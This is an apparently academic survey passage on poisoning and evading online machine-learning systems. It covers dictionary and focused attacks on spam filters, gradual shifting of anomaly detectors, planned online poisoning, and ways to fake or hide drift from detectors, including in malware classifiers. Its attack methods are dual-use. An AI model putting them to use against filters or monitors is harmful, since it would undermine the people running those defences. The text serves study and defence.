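Common words are much harder to poison. If a word occurs in 1,000 of the legitimate messages and 100 of the spam messages, its spam score rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack works mainly through rarer words, such as technical terms, which are often the filter's best evidence that a message is legitimate. If a word never occurs in real spam, 101 attack messages push its score above 0.5 as long as fewer than about 2% of legitimate messages contain it.

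Every label in this attack is true, so better labelling would not prevent it.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it is. By their count, 204 Usenet messages contain about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so 101 contain about 3.2 times as many. Message length doesn't limit the attack because SpamBayes counts how many messages contain each word, so one message of 90,000 different words raises 90,000 counts at once. In his dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), Nelson also tested a list of only 25,000 Usenet words, and 101 messages still made the filter unusable. By the same arithmetic, those messages contain about nine-tenths as many words as the original mail.

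An operator could refuse to train on very long messages, but the attacker could then spread the 25,000 words over shorter ones. Including each word 101 times would take about 8,800 messages of average length. "Turbine" would still reach 0.79, but the attack would nearly double the training set, so it would be much easier to notice.

Moving the filter's thresholds after the attack does not repair the damage. Nelson and colleagues used half of the training data to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. The attack apparently mixed up the order of the scores as well as raising them.

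### Blocking one particular message

In the *focused attack*, the attacker wants the filter to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, and fills spam with words that the email is likely to contain. This takes far fewer words than a dictionary attack.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a filter with 5,000 training messages, half of them spam, and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 as 16% of the original mail, but it is 6% of 5,000, so one of these figures must be wrong.) When the attacker used 100 messages and guessed half of the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

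Wrong guesses weaken the attack very little. Suppose two words each occur in 10 of the 2,500 legitimate messages and 10 of the 2,500 spam messages, so both score 0.50. If the 300 attack messages contain the first word but not the second, the first rises to 0.97 and the second falls only to 0.47, because there is now more spam that doesn't contain it.

The focused attack is also harder to detect. A check that measures how each message would affect the filter's accuracy caught every dictionary attack message in a small test. It could not tell focused attack messages from other spam, because focused attacks target an email that hasn't arrived yet.

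### The dispute over whether poisoning worked

Two years before these experiments, people who built spam filters still disagreed about whether poisoning worked at all. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that their opinions matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products did not rely on word statistics, said spammers could poison filters that did. Process Software, which sold such a filter, said poisoning had little effect. Paul Graham, who had popularised such filters, had argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't guess the words most typical of a person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names and terms from work.

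Much of the published evidence concerned evasion, but one study tested something close to the dictionary attack. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming added his own test of a filter that trained on all its verdicts. Such a filter may estimate how typical a word is of spam by calculating the share of spam messages that contain it. An attacker can lower this share for every spam word at once by sending spam that contains none of them. If "prize" occurs in 300 of 1,000 spam messages, its share is 30%, but another 9,000 spam messages without the word reduce it to 3%.

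He therefore sent the filter messages that each contained one invented word, under a header copied from real spam so that the filter would classify them as spam and train on them. The filter had caught 99.80% of the 3,417 real spam messages in his own mail. After he added 341,700 one-word messages, it caught slightly less than 97% and let 101 through, or one for about every 3,400 poison messages. He concluded that poisoning was real, but "either impractical or defeatable".

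That verdict was fair for his own attack, but not for poisoning in general. The dictionary attack needed only 101 messages to disrupt more than a third of legitimate mail. It largely gets around Graham's argument, because an attacker who includes nearly every word doesn't need to know which ones matter to the victim. Graham-Cumming's advice to retrain regularly is sensible against good-word attacks, but each retraining on new mail gives a dictionary attacker another chance to poison the training set.

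None of this proves that spammers used such attacks. Nelson reproduces four real emails that look suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks. They advertise nothing, and three contain many rare words. Someone may have sent them to poison filters, but they could also have been failed attempts at something else.

### Why forgetting helps the attacker

Training on more mail gives SpamBayes some protection. If the filter had trained on ten times as much mail, with "turbine" appearing at the same rate, the same 101 attack messages would have raised the word's score to 0.50 instead of 0.91. A filter that discards old mail to keep up with drift loses this protection.

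The damage from poisoning is easiest to calculate for an *anomaly detector*, which learns only what normal data looks like. A simple version represents each input as a point and uses the average of past inputs as its centre. It accepts any input within a distance r of the centre and learns only from inputs it accepts.

Suppose the attacker has a malicious input a distance D outside this sphere. They send harmless inputs on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts each of them and moves its centre a little in that direction. Once the centre has moved by D, the detector accepts the malicious input too.

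If the detector remembers everything and has seen n inputs, the next one moves the centre by about r/n. The steps shrink as n grows. Starting from n₀ clean inputs, they add up to about r·ln(n/n₀), so a displacement of D requires a total of

n = n₀ · e^(D/r)

inputs. If the detector instead uses a fixed step size η, every poisoned input moves the centre by ηr, and the attacker needs only

D/(ηr)

of them. The table gives the number of poisoned inputs for a detector that starts with 1,000 clean ones.

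| Distance D, in radii | Remembers everything | Fixed step of 0.001 | Fixed step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last column partly reflects a very short memory, since a step of 0.01 gives each new input ten times the influence it would have in an average of 1,000. A step of 0.001 is a fairer comparison, and even then the attacker needs 29 times fewer inputs at a distance of five radii than against a classifier that remembers everything. At a distance of one radius, remembering everything barely helps the classifier.

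Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph proved the result for unlimited memory in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give another proof. If D is measured in radii, then after i poisoned inputs

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n₀)

so the attacker needs at least n₀(e^D − 1) of them. The bound holds even for an attacker who knows everything about the detector and supplies all of its training data once the attack begins.

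Kloft and Laskov then limit the memory to n inputs. The outcome depends on which old input the detector drops when a new one arrives. If it subtracts the current average, which is the same as a fixed step of 1/n, the displacement under the best attack is exactly

D = i/n

Dropping a random input gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov argue that dropping the oldest is no safer.

An attacker can still shift a classifier that makes room for each new input by dropping the stored input most similar to it. This rule should make similar poisoned inputs mostly replace each other and leave the varied older data in place. But the attacker can place each poisoned input as far as possible in the chosen direction while keeping it closest to the stored input they want to replace. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, with 100 stored inputs and 500 poisoned ones, the displacement grew in proportion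 to the number of poisoned inputs, and it grew faster when the inputs had more features. With many features, this rule was even less secure than subtracting the average.

### When the attacker controls only part of the stream

These results assume that the attacker supplies every input, which is rare in practice. Suppose that each new input comes from the attacker with probability ν, and otherwise from ordinary users whose inputs average out to the original centre. With a fixed step of 1/n, the centre moves on average by

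[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

radii per input. The first term is the attacker's push, which always has the same strength. The second is the pull of legitimate inputs, which grows as the centre moves away from them. The two cancel out at D = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov's exact formula for the average displacement after i inputs is

E(D) = (1 − c) · ν/(1 − ν), with c = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i

An attacker who controls 10% of the stream can therefore move the centre by at most 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by five radii, they would need five-sixths of the stream. The memory size n affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With n = 1,000 and 10% of the stream, the average displacement is 0.07 radii after 1,000 inputs. In this model, limiting an attacker's share improves security more than lengthening the memory does, and it doesn't make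 the detector slower to adapt.

The formula assumes that the detector learns from every legitimate input, even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial. A real detector of this kind rejects inputs outside its sphere, so as the centre moves away, it rejects more legitimate inputs and their pull on the centre weakens. This is the problem of selective labels again, and the attacker makes it worse. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a detector that stops learning when its false alarms become too frequent, and they find that this also limits what the attacker can gain. They report that experiments with real web traffic confirmed their bounds.

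Forgetting also helps once an attack ends. If the detector learns from all legitimate inputs, a fixed step of 0.01 halves the displacement after 69 inputs. A detector that retains 148,000 inputs, nearly all of them poison, needs another 148,000 legitimate ones to halve it. But if the detector learns only from inputs it accepts, both versions may fail to recover, because after a shift of five radii most legitimate inputs lie outside the sphere.

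### Choosing when to poison

So far, the attacker has repeated one kind of message. A more sophisticated attacker treats poisoning as a *control problem*, in which the classifier's weights are the state, the update rule determines how the state changes, and the training examples are the control inputs. Since each example affects all later weights, the attacker has to decide when to intervene as well as how.

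Wang and Chaudhuri (*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, 2018) studied an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples. Their classifier was a logistic regression updated by online gradient descent on streams of 400 examples. They used one artificial dataset and three real ones, including one of spam and legitimate email. For each example, they calculated how a small change would affect all later weights, then changed the example in the most harmful direction.

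The attacker may want either to make the final classifier as bad as possible or to maximise the harm over the whole stream. The second goal better fits a filter in daily use. The table shows where an attack that alters one unbroken run of examples did the most damage.

| Step size | Harm to the final classifier | Harm over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start |
| Falls as 1/√t | End | Start |
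| Falls as 1/t | Start | Start |

Attacks that took the order of the examples into account did more damage than the best of the simpler attacks, which ignored the order or just flipped labels. The order-aware attacks were highly effective on the real datasets but not on the artificial one.

All of the order-aware attacks worked best when the step size fell as 1/t, the setting in which later examples have the least influence. This seems to contradict the results for anomaly detectors, where shrinking steps protect the centre. The results differ because the attacks start at different times. The anomaly detector had 1,000 clean inputs before the first poisoned one, but the attacker in Wang and Chaudhuri's tests could alter the first examples in the stream. Shrinking steps preserve what the classifier learned first, including any poison. Early examples also had a large effect in most of these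 tests, because the 1/t schedule started with a step of 0.25, 50 times the constant step.

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using classifiers that don't depend heavily on any small set of examples. One option is to average the weights over the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test it.

This attacker also gains nothing from the ability to change labels. The update depends only on the product of the label and the features, so reversing the sign of every feature has the same effect as reversing the label. This is another way a correctly labeled example can cause a harmful update, though it doesn't apply directly to a spam filter, because word counts can't be negative.

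### Attacking without knowing the future

Real attackers don't know what mail will arrive tomorrow, so *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) considers an attacker who sees each example as it arrives and may alter it, knowing only the examples so far. The attacker tries to minimise the sum, over time, of how far the weights are from their target values and how much each example was changed, with later steps counting slightly less.

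One of their methods works as follows:

1. Use past examples as a model of what will arrive next.
2. Plan the best series of changes for the next h examples.
3. Make only the first change, observe what happens and plan again.

In a small demonstration, an attacker targeted a program that sorts numbers into two groups and tracks each group's centre. The true centres were −1 and +1. The program's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to drive them to −3 and +3. Each attack ran for 500 steps.

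| Attack | Total cost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Minimising only the immediate cost | 3,372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knowing the whole future | 1,256 |

The attacker that planned ahead did almost as well as one that knew the future. It made large changes at first, despite their high penalty, and later needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. The short-sighted attacker never made the large early changes, so the centres moved towards their true values.

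On ten real datasets, the short-sighted attack was only slightly better than no attack. An attack that planned 80 steps ahead did as well as one with full knowledge of the future on all seven datasets where Zhang and colleagues used it. On the other three, their 24-hour limit on computing time let them plan only 20 steps ahead, and the planning attack did worse.

They also prove a limit on what the attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution of the data instead of knowing it. The loss is at most

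γ·C_max·ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount per step, C_max is the largest possible cost of one step and ε measures the error in the attacker's model of the data. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the bound equals 9,900·C_max·ε. Since the total cost can never exceed 100·C_max, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01. Even an attacker with a perfect model would not know which examples come next, and the bound doesn't cover the resulting cost. The only evidence that planning can nearly match full knowledge of the future comes from the experiments.

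This attacker can intercept and alter every example, including those from honest users, whereas a spammer can only add messages. The data also came from a fixed distribution, so the attacker's model of it kept improving, whereas drift would make the attacker's planning harder.

### A sudden collapse

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an attacker who alters labels instead of inputs. The labels are numerical scores, and the attacker replaces each true score y with a blend

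(1 − a)·y + a·y*

where y* is the score that the attacker would like the classifier to give. The larger a is, the more the attack costs, and C sets the price.

For a linear classifier that updates on very large batches, the best value of a has a simple form. The classifier learns the blend, so in the long run it ends up a fraction a of the way from the truth to the attacker's target. The attacker then pays in proportion to (1 − a)² for the remaining distance and Ca² for the changes. The sum is smallest at

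a = 1/(1 + C)

Suppose the attacker wants every score to have the opposite sign, so that y* = −y. The classifier then learns (1 − 2a)·y. At C = 1.1, a is 0.476, so each score shrinks to about 5% of its true value but keeps its sign, and every classification is still correct. At C = 0.9, a is 0.526, so every sign flips and every classification is wrong. In this model, accuracy drops from 100% to zero as C falls below 1.

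An operator who monitored only accuracy would therefore get no warning of the attack. Monitoring the size of the scores would reveal it, because the scores shrink steadily towards zero as the attack gets stronger.

Small batches make things worse. If the attacker minimises short-term cost and uses the same a for a whole batch of P examples, the classifier ends up on average a fraction

1 / (1 + C·P/(P + 2))

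of the way to the target. At C = 1, this is 0.50 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of 10 and 0.75 for single examples. With one example at a time, the attacker can choose the a that suits it best. An attacker who can set a separately for each example achieves 0.75 with any batch size.

An attacker who can alter only a fraction ρ of the labels in each large batch moves the classifier a fraction 1/(1 + C/ρ) of the way. At C = 1 and ρ = 10%, that is about 0.09. As with the anomaly detector, the damage is much smaller when the attacker controls only a small share of the labels. But this formula assumes the attacker doesn't know about the unaltered labels and so doesn't compensate for them.

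Margiotta and colleagues found similar behaviour in classifiers learning to distinguish real images of the digits 1 and 7 or of cats and dogs. Accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength in every case, and smaller batches were more vulnerable. Iftee and colleagues (2025) and Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) extended online poisoning to test-time adaptation, in which networks learn without labels. Iftee and colleagues also found that small batches made the damage worse.

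Margiotta and colleagues also report that short-sighted, or "greedy", attacks are nearly as good as attacks with full knowledge of the future, whereas Zhang and colleagues found them almost useless. The two papers define greedy attacks differently. Zhang's greedy attacker gives the next step no extra weight. Margiotta's also looks only one step ahead, but multiplies the harm at that step by a large number, 50 in the main simulations of linear classifiers, to stand in for all the later harm. An attacker who chooses this number well gets most of the benefit of planning with very little computation.

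### Slow preparation and sudden damage

An attacker who controls the timing can also poison the examples so gradually that no single update looks unusual. Nelson tested this "Boiling Frog" attack on a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector learns the main patterns of variation in traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. The attacker adds junk traffic along one route so that, after retraining, the detector treats large variations there as normal.

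In the test, the detector retrained every week and the attacker increased the junk by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% each week. At 5% and 15%, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. An increase of 15% a week quadruples the junk in ten weeks, while 1% a week adds only a tenth.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage attack. In the *accumulative phase*, the attacker submits a series of poisoned batches that make the model increasingly sensitive to a specific *trigger batch*, without obvious signs of damage. The attacker then submits the trigger batch, and a single update on it ruins the model. According to *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), the attack starts from a model that has already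 trained on the stream for a while, and the attacker adjusts the poison to the model's current state.

The effect of an update on the linear classifier above depends on how much earlier poison has changed its scores. If earlier poison has reduced them to 4% of their true values, the classifier still classifies everything correctly. But one more update that lowers every score by 5% of its true value takes the scores to −1% and makes every classification wrong. The same update to a clean classifier would leave the scores at 95% and change no classifications.

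Pang and colleagues report that the damage occurs before a monitor can notice and intervene. They also tested anomaly detection and *gradient clipping*, which limits how far one update can move the weights, and found that their attack could get past both. The linear example suggests that clipping may not be enough because the preparation can consist of many small updates, and the final update that follows doesn't have to be large.

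## Detecting drift, and deceiving the detector

An operator can respond to a slow poisoning attack or a new spam campaign only after noticing that something has changed. A *drift detector* is a test that raises an alarm, or selects examples for review, when the data seems to have changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes detectors with two alarm levels. At the warning level, the system starts storing recent examples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. At the drift level, the new classifier replaces the old one. Anyone who can set off the alarm therefore has some influence over what the next classifier learns.

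### Watching the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, is one of the first and most popular detectors. It tracks how often the classifier is wrong. If the error rate over the first i examples is p, its standard deviation is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s > p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s > p_min + 3s_min.

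Suppose a spam filter has misclassified 50 of its first 1,000 messages, and p + s is now at its lowest. Then p_min is 0.05, s_min is 0.0069 and the drift level is 0.0707. If the filter starts to get 20% of new messages wrong, the alarm comes after about 100 new messages. If the change came after 10,000 messages at the same 5% error rate, the alarm would take about 300 new messages, because a longer history dilutes the new errors more. A later version, RDDM, discards old examples. Another, EDDM, measures the distance between consecutive errors, so it reacts faster to gradual drift but is less sensitive to sudden drift.

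All of this requires correct labels. DDM counts an error when the prediction differs from the label, but a pseudo-label is just the classifier's own prediction, so p and s are always zero and DDM never raises an alarm. When the self-training filter let through 200 fake invoices and learned them as legitimate, it was wrong every time, but DDM would have measured no errors.

Selective labels cause a similar problem. Suppose a filter delivers 500 messages, 10 of them spam, and blocks 500, 100 of them legitimate. Its true error rate is 11%, but the rate calculated from the reports of users who read only their inbox is 2%. If the filter then becomes stricter, delivering 400 messages, 5 of them spam, and blocking 600, 195 of them legitimate, the reported error rate falls to 1.25% while the true rate rises to 20%.

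### Comparing old and new data

Other detectors compare recent data with older data. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is a 2007 method by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà. It keeps a window of recent numbers and looks for a point that divides the window into an older part with n₀ numbers and a newer part with n₁, such that the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

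If it finds one, it signals drift and drops old data. The setting δ limits how often false alarms occur.

The numbers ADWIN monitors can be the classifier's errors, in which case it needs labels, as DDM does. They can also describe the inputs. Suppose 5% of the last 2,000 messages contained the word "invoice", and then half of the next 400 messages are fake invoices. The word's share in those 400 rises to about 52%. With δ = 0.002, the threshold ε is 0.15. The share has risen by about 0.47, so ADWIN signals drift without any labels.

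A detector that monitors only inputs would miss the traveller's change of mind about her newsletter. It also raises alarms about harmless changes. Portuguese words become common when the Lisbon office opens, and the detector would flag this even if the filter made no more mistakes than before. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that false alarms waste labelling effort and make people lose trust in the detector.

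### Faking a change or hiding one

An attacker can fake a change so that the system adapts when it shouldn't, or can hide a real change or slow the system's response to it. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

In the example with 1,000 messages, 14 misclassified messages in a row are enough to signal drift. The warning comes after the seventh, so the system trains the replacement classifier only on messages from the attacker. A sensible operator would require more data before replacing a classifier, but the attacker could respond by sending more messages.

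A spammer can hide a change by sending 19 blatant spam messages for every disguised one that gets through. The filter classifies the blatant ones correctly, so its error rate on the spammer's mail is 5%, the same as on everything else. DDM would not detect that more spam was reaching the inbox, even with a true label for every message.

Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning attacks on such systems into two types:

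- In *instance-based* poisoning, the attacker inserts separate corrupted examples, with wrong labels or altered features. Korycki and Krawczyk expect these to distort the response to real drift, making it too weak or too strong, but not to cause false alarms. Filters for noise or outliers may catch them if they are rare.
- In *concept-based* poisoning, the inserted examples form a coherent group, as examples of a real new concept would. This takes considerable knowledge of the data. It can cause false alarms, send the adaptation in the wrong direction or cancel it out, and outlier filters don't help.

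They also mention a problem that arises even if every label is correct. When experts label only a few examples, a fake change directs them to the attacker's examples and uses up their time.

The hard part is telling a fake concept from a real one. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes increasingly common as the stream goes on, while the attacker supplies only a small part of the data, perhaps in bursts. A patient attacker with enough accounts can break that assumption. For spam, it isn't clear what would count as a fake change, since the dictionary attack in the previous section consisted of real spam with correct labels.

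### A detector that gives outliers less influence

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector uses a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns to compress examples and reconstruct them. If x̃ is the reconstruction of an example's features x, and ỹ that of its label y, the reconstruction error is

R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

The detector averages R over small batches of 25 to 100 examples and calculates whether the average is rising or falling. It signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the later one.

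Two additions protect the network's own training from poisoned data. A *robust gradient* reduces the influence of examples with extreme losses. A *robust energy function* includes a noise model and switches off inputs that seem corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk ran their experiments on twelve data streams, six artificial and six real, with between one and ten million examples each. For the instance-based attack, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples, chosen at random. For the concept-based attack, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. They compared their detector with five others, all paired with the same kind of classifier.

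The paper's robustness score is hard to interpret. Its formula measures the share of accuracy that the attack destroys, so low values should be good, but in the paper higher values are better. The paper's weights are equal and add up to 1, which should limit the score to at most 0.2, but most of the published scores are higher. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking the detectors. The new detector came first on all twelve streams under both attacks, with average scores of 0.82 for wrong labels and 0.75 for fake concepts. The best of the other five averaged 0.66 and 0.46. The new detector also came first on every stream when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels.

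The next table gives average scores for versions of the detector with and without the two additions, across tests with all or only some of the labels.

| Version | Wrong labels | Fake concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Robust energy function only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The robust gradient helps more against scattered wrong labels, and the energy function helps more against coherent groups, so most of the benefit seems to come from the protection against poisoning rather than the neural network.

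None of the attacks were adapted to the detector, though. The wrong labels were random, and standard generators produced the fake concepts. An attacker who knew that the detector gives less weight to extreme examples would presumably send less extreme ones, as in the "Boiling Frog" attack on network traffic.

### Drift that averages out

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) describes data that changes in a pattern the detector can't register. Suppose a detector compares the last 100 messages with the 100 before them. A spammer uses one template for 50 messages, another for the next 50, and keeps alternating. Every stretch of 100 messages contains 50 of each, so the two windows always have the same mix.

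Let the data at time t be a mixture of two distributions P and Q, with a share f(t) from P. Hinder and colleagues prove that a detector with unlimited data misses the drift exactly when f has the same average in both windows of every pair it compares. The result doesn't depend on how the detector measures the difference between windows, so a better statistical test wouldn't help.

| What the detector compares with the latest l examples | Drift that escapes it |
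|---|---|
| The l examples before them | Any pattern that repeats every l examples |
| A fixed set from the start of the stream | A pattern that repeats every l examples and has the same average as the fixed set |
| Everything before them | Any change within the initial period, followed by a constant mix equal to that period's average |

They tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. Each detector tested for drift repeatedly along the stream, and they recorded the lowest p-value, which should be close to zero if there is drift. On the stream with the repeating pattern, the detector with two sliding windows of 100 examples gave a lowest p-value between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs, which is no evidence of drift. On the same stream, a detector that compared the latest examples with everything before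 them gave values of 0.00. The results matched the theory in all but one case.

An operator can combine detectors with different windows, so that a pattern must evade all of them. But a pattern that repeats every 50 messages evades sliding windows of both 100 and 150, since both lengths are multiples of 50. If the windows are 100 and 101 messages long, lengths with no common factor, only a constant mix evades both in a long stream. Hinder and colleagues also mention detectors that look for any change within a single window, which these patterns don't evade.

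A detector can also fail if it checks each word separately, because it then misses changes in how words combine. Suppose "gift" and "card" each appear in 10% of messages, at first mostly apart and later always together. Each word's share stays at 10%, so the detector doesn't report drift.

It is unclear how practical such attacks are. Hinder and colleagues warn that their constructions may be numerically unstable. The spammer would also have to know the window length and control the mix of messages exactly, even though other people's mail arrives in between. But in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the spammer who alternates between two lists of good words produces a repeating pattern without trying to deceive a detector.

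The same blind spot can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where pressure varies with demand over the day and the week. With windows of one day, the detector reacted to weekends. With windows of one week, the weekly pattern averaged out and the detector mainly found the leak.

### Keeping some features out of the classifier

An attacker can fool the classifier and the detector together if both depend on the same information. MD3, an earlier detector by Sethi and Kantardzic, raises an alarm when unusually many inputs fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. This avoids many false alarms, because changes elsewhere seldom affect accuracy. But an attacker who probes the classifier can learn which inputs it accepts confidently and send only those.

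Their remedy is to hide some of the informative features from the attacker. Suppose there are two features, both equal to 1 in legitimate inputs and 0 in malicious ones. If the classifier uses both, an attacker can learn from its outputs that both matter and imitate legitimate inputs perfectly. If it uses only the first, the attacker can learn that the first must be 1, but probing cannot reveal whether the second matters. An attacker who leaves the second feature at 0 will get past this classifier, but a second classifier that uses only that feature will disagree with the first.

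The full method works as follows:

1. Rank the features by how informative they are and deal them out alternately to two models.
2. Use the *prediction model* for all verdicts, and keep the output of the *detection model* secret.
3. Track how often the two models disagree. This needs no labels.
4. If the rate of disagreement moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, ask experts to label a batch of new examples.
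5. If accuracy on that batch has fallen significantly, retrain both models.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets: one artificial, one of mouse movements by people and bots, one of phishing websites and one of handwritten digits. A simulated attacker probed the prediction model, discarded the attempts that seemed uncertain and attacked with the rest. After the system retrained, the attacker started again, for five rounds in all. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

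| Method | Accuracy | Examples labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Never retraining | 53.4% | 0% |
| Watching the uncertain region (MD3) | 61.3% | 1% |
| Hidden features, same split throughout | 92.2% | 6% |
| Hidden features, new split after each attack | 93.9% | 5% |
| Watching the error rate with every label | 95.8% | 100% |

The hidden features therefore gave most of the benefit of full labelling with about a twentieth of the labels. With the same split throughout, the system raised 24 alarms for 20 attacks, so some labelling was wasted. Making a new split after each attack gave slightly better accuracy and no extra alarms, but it moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where a patient attacker can learn about them.

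The disagreements also help to choose which examples to label. In a test on the artificial data, 10% of the examples were malicious and experts could label only a tenth of the batch. With random selection, 10% of the labelled examples were malicious, and the retrained system's F1 score was 0.72. When up to half of the labels went to examples the models disagreed on, 43% were malicious and the score rose to 0.86.

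The main drawback of hiding features is that the prediction model can't use some informative ones. The data must contain enough informative features to train two accurate models, and evasion may become easier because the attacker has fewer features to imitate. Hiding only 10% of the important features barely changed accuracy but caused false alarms on two of the datasets. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

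The design also assumes that attackers probe the classifier to learn what legitimate inputs look like. But a spammer who has received a genuine invoice can copy it, including the hidden features, without knowing which features those are. Both models also have to retrain on real labels. If they trained on the prediction model's outputs instead, the detection model would learn to match them, and the disagreement that triggers the alarm would disappear.

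### Malware classifiers paired with a detector

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, University of Toronto and Vector Institute, August 2026) tests attacks on a classifier and its drift detector together. The detectors rank programs by how unusual they are, and an analyst reviews the highest-ranked ones, 500 in most tests. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious program harmless and the detector ranks it too low for review.

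| | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | January to December 2019 |
| Training programs, malicious and harmless | 4,741 and 17,565 | 4,542 and 40,947 |
| Test month | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Test programs, malicious and harmless | 2,494 and 3,718 | 406 and 3,697 |

The analyst therefore examines about 8% of the Windows programs and 12% of the Android ones, a generous budget for human review.

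The two detectors define "unusual" differently. *CADE* uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each program to a point and can reconstruct the program from it. Its training pulls programs of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart. If d is a program's distance from the centre of a class, d̃ is the median distance for that class in training and b is a constant, the program's anomaly score for the class is

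|d − d̃| / (b·d̃)

CADE ranks each program by the lower of its two scores, so a program has to look unusual for both classes to rank high.

*Transcendent* calculates a p-value for each class, which is the share of that class's training programs that fit the class no better than the new program does. It multiplies the p-value for the predicted class by 1 minus the p-value for the other class. A program with p-values of 0.40 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "malicious" scores 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. One with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 fits neither class and scores about 0.02, so the analyst examines it first. In this study, a program fits a class better the farther it is from a boundary between the classes, on that class's side. *Transcendent* drew that boundary using either an autoencoder like CADE's or the last internal layer of the malware classifier.

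The attacker has no direct access to these models but knows 10% of the harmless and 10% of the malicious training programs. The attacker uses these to build a stand-in for either the classifier or the autoencoder, then uses the stand-in to find a single change in feature values to apply to every malicious program. The attack succeeded against the classifier alone for 71% to 100% of the programs, depending on the dataset, the stand-in and the size of the change. Larger changes generally worked better.

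With CADE added, making an already large change larger could lower the attack's success rate. As a simplified example in one dimension, suppose harmless programs cluster around 2, at a median distance of 1, malicious ones cluster around 8, and the classifier's boundary is at 5. Moving a malicious program from 8 to 3 gets it past the classifier and leaves it at a normal distance from the harmless centre. Moving it to −6 makes the classifier more confident that it is harmless, because it is further from the boundary. But it is also 8 away from the harmless centre and 14 from the malicious one, so CADE ranks it as highly unusual.

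Transcendent would treat the program at −6 as typical, because it is so far from the boundary. When the attacker designs large changes against the stand-in classifier, the method favours positions that are confidently classified as harmless, so these changes did better against Transcendent than against CADE. On the Windows data, the attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal layer than when it used the autoencoder. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training, which does not force the two classes far apart in that layer. The result also fits Sethi and Kantardzic's argument for giving the detector information that the classifier doesn't use.

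The poisoning attack adds the same change to harmless programs, which enter the training set with correct labels. The retrained classifier should then treat the change as a sign of harmless software. When the change was large, the attack worked against the classifier alone on at least 87% of the malicious programs, with as few as 100 poisoned programs on the Windows data.

Adding more poisoned programs could make the attack less successful against the pair, both for CADE and for Transcendent with an autoencoder. The autoencoder must keep the poisoned programs' points apart to reconstruct each program, and there is limited room near the harmless centre. As that area fills up, the autoencoder places programs that carry the change, including the attacker's malware, further out. In one test with a small autoencoder on the Windows data, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000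 raised the malware's average distance from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. In a larger autoencoder, which had more room, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59.

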